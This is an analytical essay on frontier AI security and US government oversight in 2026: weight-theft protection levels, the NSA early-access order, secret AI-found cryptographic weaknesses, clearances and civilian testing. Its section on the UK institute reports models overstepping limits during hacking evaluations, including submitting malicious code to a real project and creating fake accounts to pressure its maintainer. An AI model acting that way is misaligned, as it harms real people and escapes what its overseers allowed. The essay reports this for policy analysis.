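A frontier model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so a thief could carry it away on one portable drive. With enough rented chips, the thief could run it without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. Developers and defence agencies both want to prevent this, even if they disagree about contract terms. The agencies can help protect the weights, and they want to learn early what a new model can do. But working with them brings secrecy, security clearances and extra copies of the model.

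### Protecting weights from state-backed thieves

RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a five-level security scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The levels differ in which attackers a developer should usually be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers a developer should usually stop | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
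| 3 | Criminal gangs and company insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

To move up the scale, a developer has to keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people near them, and limit how much data can leave the computers that hold them. These measures slow down researchers who want to experiment on the newest model. RAND thought companies would need help from the national security agencies to reach level 5.

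Companies seldom say which security level they have reached. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders but not the most sophisticated state attackers, a goal that roughly matches level 3. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) said both companies had "tightened security around our most capable models", without giving details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether either company has reached level 4. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' unpublished research.

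The National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, is well placed to help AI companies with security. It can warn them about particular hacking groups and test their defences by trying to break in. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 8 December, in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, that the agency was working with AI companies against foreign spies.

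### Early access for the government

Officials became much more interested in unreleased models after Anthropic held back Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in common software. Anthropic first gave a preview to 150 organisations and experts in cyber defence, so that they could start repairing the flaws. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which offers the government a similar head start. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for four steps:

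1. The NSA, the Treasury and the civilian cyber agency CISA develop a classified test of how well a model can hack.
2. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides which models are "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as banks and power grids.

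The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before its public release. If the partners had it for six weeks before that release, the government would have had it for about ten weeks.

Developers can refuse the third and fourth steps but not the second. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute said in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order forbids agencies from turning the programme into a licensing system. It sets no security standard for developers' own computers, so it does little directly to protect model weights from theft.

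An earlier draft asked for a 90-day review. Trump rejected it because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, and his adviser David Sacks said that companies could comply with the shorter period without delaying releases. A developer that produced a new model every two months would have finished the next one before a 90-day review of the last one ended.

Officials completed the detailed rules in August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but did not publish them (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). People who had attended briefings told Axios that the rules cover only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but define neither term. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the government must keep the models in high-security environments and log who uses them, and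 employees would have limited access during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, which would hinder a company that uses its newest model to do research.

The rules exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download. The government can test these only after release, so it gets no time to prepare for a dangerous one. Nolan points out that the exclusion covers the Chinese models that worry US officials most, although their developers were unlikely to volunteer them for an NSA review.

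It is hard to tell how well the programme has worked. In late August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models", but did not say whether any developer had provided an unreleased one (Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026)). By December, VandeHei was reporting that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". If officials can stop a release, the programme is not voluntary in practice, but VandeHei does not name the models or explain what a rejection involved.

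Access has been uneven within the government too. CISA, which protects civilian networks, got full use of the Mythos preview only in June, and without clear guidance from the White House, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The NSA was using versions of Mythos by August, even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Officials told The New York Times that the agency was testing the defences of American military networks and looking for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Parts of the NSA then temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of an export-control dispute between Anthropic and the administration.

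### Forecasts that developers make for the Pentagon

The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with frontier developers also provide for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict what their next models might make possible. The stated aim is to "avoid strategic surprise".

In the excerpt published by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf objects to more than the conflict of interest described earlier. Khlaaf doubts that the companies are competent to design safeguards, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken into other companies' networks during tests. Khlaaf also considers letting companies decide which risks matter a "subversion of democratic processes" and believes the public would do better to rely on independent assessors.

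Khlaaf is right that a developer should not certify its own product, but forecasting is different because nobody outside the company has used its unreleased model, so an independent assessor would have to start from what the developer reports. A developer may still exaggerate, since a frightening forecast also advertises its next model. The Pentagon could discourage this by recording each prediction with a date and a probability, having an outside body score the predictions a year later, and giving less weight to forecasts from companies that are repeatedly wrong.

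### The cryptography findings

In 2026 the companies gave the government a warning of this kind. Secure websites, payments and messages depend on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. For example, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering them from the product takes an impractical amount of computing. A large quantum computer could solve some of these problems, so the US standards agency, NIST, has published "post-quantum" standards based on different problems. Most organisations have not finished switching to them. A mathematical shortcut that worked on ordinary computers would make the old encryption unsafe even without a quantum computer.

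At first, research on using AI to break codes was public. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could not be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was still choosing new ones.

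Other findings stayed secret. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 2 December the government announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, and urged a faster switch to the new standards.

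The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but attributes it to the Trump administration and says it is unclear whether every company complied. On 8 December the NSA said it was not slowing AI down (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). DiMolfetta notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

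In their 5 December statement, which announced no pause, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies are withholding their methods, restricting access to the findings and making it harder for their models to help develop new attacks. They plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

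The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about publishing an attack on a system in use. But she opposes slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

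Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports Goldwasser because it suggests that a third could do so too. The case for a pause is stronger if rivals are more likely to steal an attack than to find it themselves, because they can't steal one that hasn't been worked out.

Suppose a bank needs 12 months to replace its encryption, and a rival could steal an American attack after six months or develop its own after 18. A pause would protect the bank completely. If the rival needed only nine months to develop its own attack, a pause would cut the bank's exposure from six months to three. The pause would not help in either case if the bank used the extra time to put off the work. The new encryption also cannot protect messages that a rival has already copied.

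In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing the encryption standard DES discovered a powerful method of attack, strengthened the cipher against it, and kept the method secret after talks with the NSA. Academic researchers did not publish it until about 1990. Such a secret would probably last much less time today, since Anthropic needed 60 hours of a model's work and about $100,000 to find the attack on HAWK.

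### Who gains and who loses from disclosure

| Who | What they gain from fuller disclosure | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Banks, hospitals and other users | They know which systems to replace first | Attackers get a starting point before the work is finished |
| Outside cryptographers | They can check the findings and design repairs | Very little |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Credit, and customers who no longer have to guess | Part of their research lead, and perhaps officials' goodwill |
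| The NSA | A faster switch on the networks it protects | Possibly a secret way to read foreign messages |
| Rival states | Clues to an attack | Possibly their own secret attacks, as targets replace weak encryption |

The partial disclosure in December alarmed many people without giving them enough detail to judge the threat. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that neither the companies nor the government said which standards were affected, or whether the findings weakened or broke them. Online speculation then ranged from compromised ciphers to banks being days from disaster. The government's notices did not clear this up. Three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat in one notice, while the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" in another that day, according to The Rupture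 Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

Naming the affected standard would have helped a hospital with hundreds of old systems decide where to begin. It would also have shown attackers where to look, and a mathematician who knows that a weakness exists can avoid much wasted effort. A reasonable compromise would be to give the name privately to the organisations that maintain the main encryption software, then publish it on a fixed date.

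The NSA has a conflict of interest in judging that date because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. It reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told the company only after learning that someone had stolen its hacking tools. The thieves published the tools in 2017, and within weeks criminals used the flaw in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Many of those trusts had not installed Microsoft's fix. The NSA has done better in the cryptography case, warning the public sooner than the companies had expected.

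### Secrecy and clearances inside an AI company

Secrecy has also affected ordinary model testing. In June the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian testing body in the Commerce Department, was reportedly under orders to stop publishing its findings. Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let it keep publishing where possible. He pointed out that its public reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown businesses which security flaws to avoid. Outside researchers cannot repair or learn from flaws they never hear about, or correct badly designed tests they cannot see.

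Requiring security clearances would exclude more of a company's staff than export rules do, because the United States normally grants clearances only to citizens. In 2022, 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degree in China and 37% in the United States, according to the think tank MacroPolo. Some of those who studied in China will have become US citizens, but many could not join a cleared team.

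Suppose a model starts producing suspicious proofs in classified work, and the person who best understands how the developer trained it is a Canadian without a clearance. Her cleared colleagues could not show her the proofs. They would have to describe the problem vaguely, or spend weeks finding what she might have noticed in an hour. The developer could also lose her to a competitor that does no classified work.

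In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Closer vetting and monitoring might have caught this earlier. But people with clearances can still leak secrets, as Teixeira did, and their background-check records are themselves a target. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen such records on 21.5 million people. The records cover debts, affairs and foreign relatives, which a spy could use to pressure an AI researcher.

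### More copies and more suspicion

Each government site that holds a copy of a model gives thieves another place to steal it from. If each site had an independent 2% chance of a successful theft each year, five sites would together have a nearly 10% chance of at least one. A well-guarded government site may be safer than the developer's own, but a copy there adds to the total risk unless the developer removes one elsewhere. The most attractive target would be a model trained on classified files, because a thief could get both a frontier model and any secrets it had memorised.

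Cooperation may also alarm rivals. A Chinese official who reads that the NSA gets new models a month early, and uses Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, has good reason to suspect that "safety testing" includes preparing attacks. China might respond by giving its own developers less time for testing or by trying harder to steal American weights. Supporters of cooperation can reply that China would do both anyway, and there is no public evidence that the June order changed its behaviour. The United States could reduce the suspicion with little effort by separating the people who test unreleased models from those who hack foreign networks, and by publicly stating that it does so.

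### Whether anyone could check a government with the strongest models

A government that had the strongest models to itself could also become dangerous at home. Governments have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse, resign or tell a journalist. A model could replace thousands of analysts who might have objected to a search for the president's critics. If judges, opposition politicians and reporters had only weaker models, they would also find it harder to discover what the government was doing.

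A 30-day head start on a model that everyone later gets would not give a government this kind of power. A lasting lead would require officials to keep using a model after stopping its release, so VandeHei's report of rejected models matters. VandeHei compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" but still considers the handling of the encryption findings smart. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). The task force has told developers to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Much of AI oversight is therefore moving to people used to working in secret.

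Supporters of the government's role reply that private control is no more accountable. Anthropic and OpenAI also hold unreleased models and decide who may see their cryptography findings, and voters cannot remove their leaders. This is a good answer to anyone who would leave matters to the companies. Congress can also call officials to testify, and a court has overturned one of Hegseth's designations of Anthropic.

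However, those checks work only on decisions that people know about. Anthropic could challenge its designation in court because Hegseth had announced it publicly. A developer that quietly dropped a model after a classified test would probably have no published standard to appeal to and little wish to offend its regulator. Private control has weaker formal checks, but competitors, customers and departing employees limit what a company can do. If a few companies and one agency shared secrets, both sets of checks could weaken, because each side would have a reason to protect the other.

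Critics with very different politics want the rules made public. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", and Representative Lori Trahan, who wants a civilian agency to run it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the tests, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and don't rely on AI companies for money. But because they depend on the Pentagon, they would be better at finding technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

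### Testing by a civilian body

Britain gives much of this work to the AI Security Institute, which belongs to its science department.

| | NSA | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of | The Pentagon | The US Commerce Department | The British science department |
| How it gets unreleased models | Voluntary access under the June order | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
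| What the public sees | Almost nothing | Some reports, until the reported order to stop | Many results, including its own failures |
| Formal power to stop a release | None | None | None |

In the summer, the British institute disclosed that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking evaluations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. Mythos 5's actions included submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

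A civilian tester can evidently make dangerous mistakes, but the institute published what had happened and began building better controls. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that, in replays of the scenario, Mythos 5 attacked just as often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. Other developers and testers can use that finding, whereas a classified programme could have discovered the same thing and told almost nobody.

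The United States has started to build up civilian testing too. In May CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). Four weeks later the June order gave the main decision to the NSA. VandeHei argues that no other federal agency has the skill and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis. Staffing is a problem, as the government's scheme for recruiting technical experts had hired only ten people by late May (Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026)). Yet Britain has built a capable civilian tester within a few years, so the shortage is partly the result of choices about pay and priorities.

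The NSA and a civilian body could divide the testing. The NSA could run the tests that depend on classified knowledge, such as which foreign systems a model might attack and which methods other states already use. The civilian body could test for everything else, including deception and help with biological weapons, and publish a summary for each model. It could also report how many models the NSA had reviewed, how long the NSA had kept them and how many releases it had delayed, without revealing what the classified tests contained.

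American rules may also limit what the British institute can do. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in October, and that it was unclear whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute could no longer test American models before their public release.
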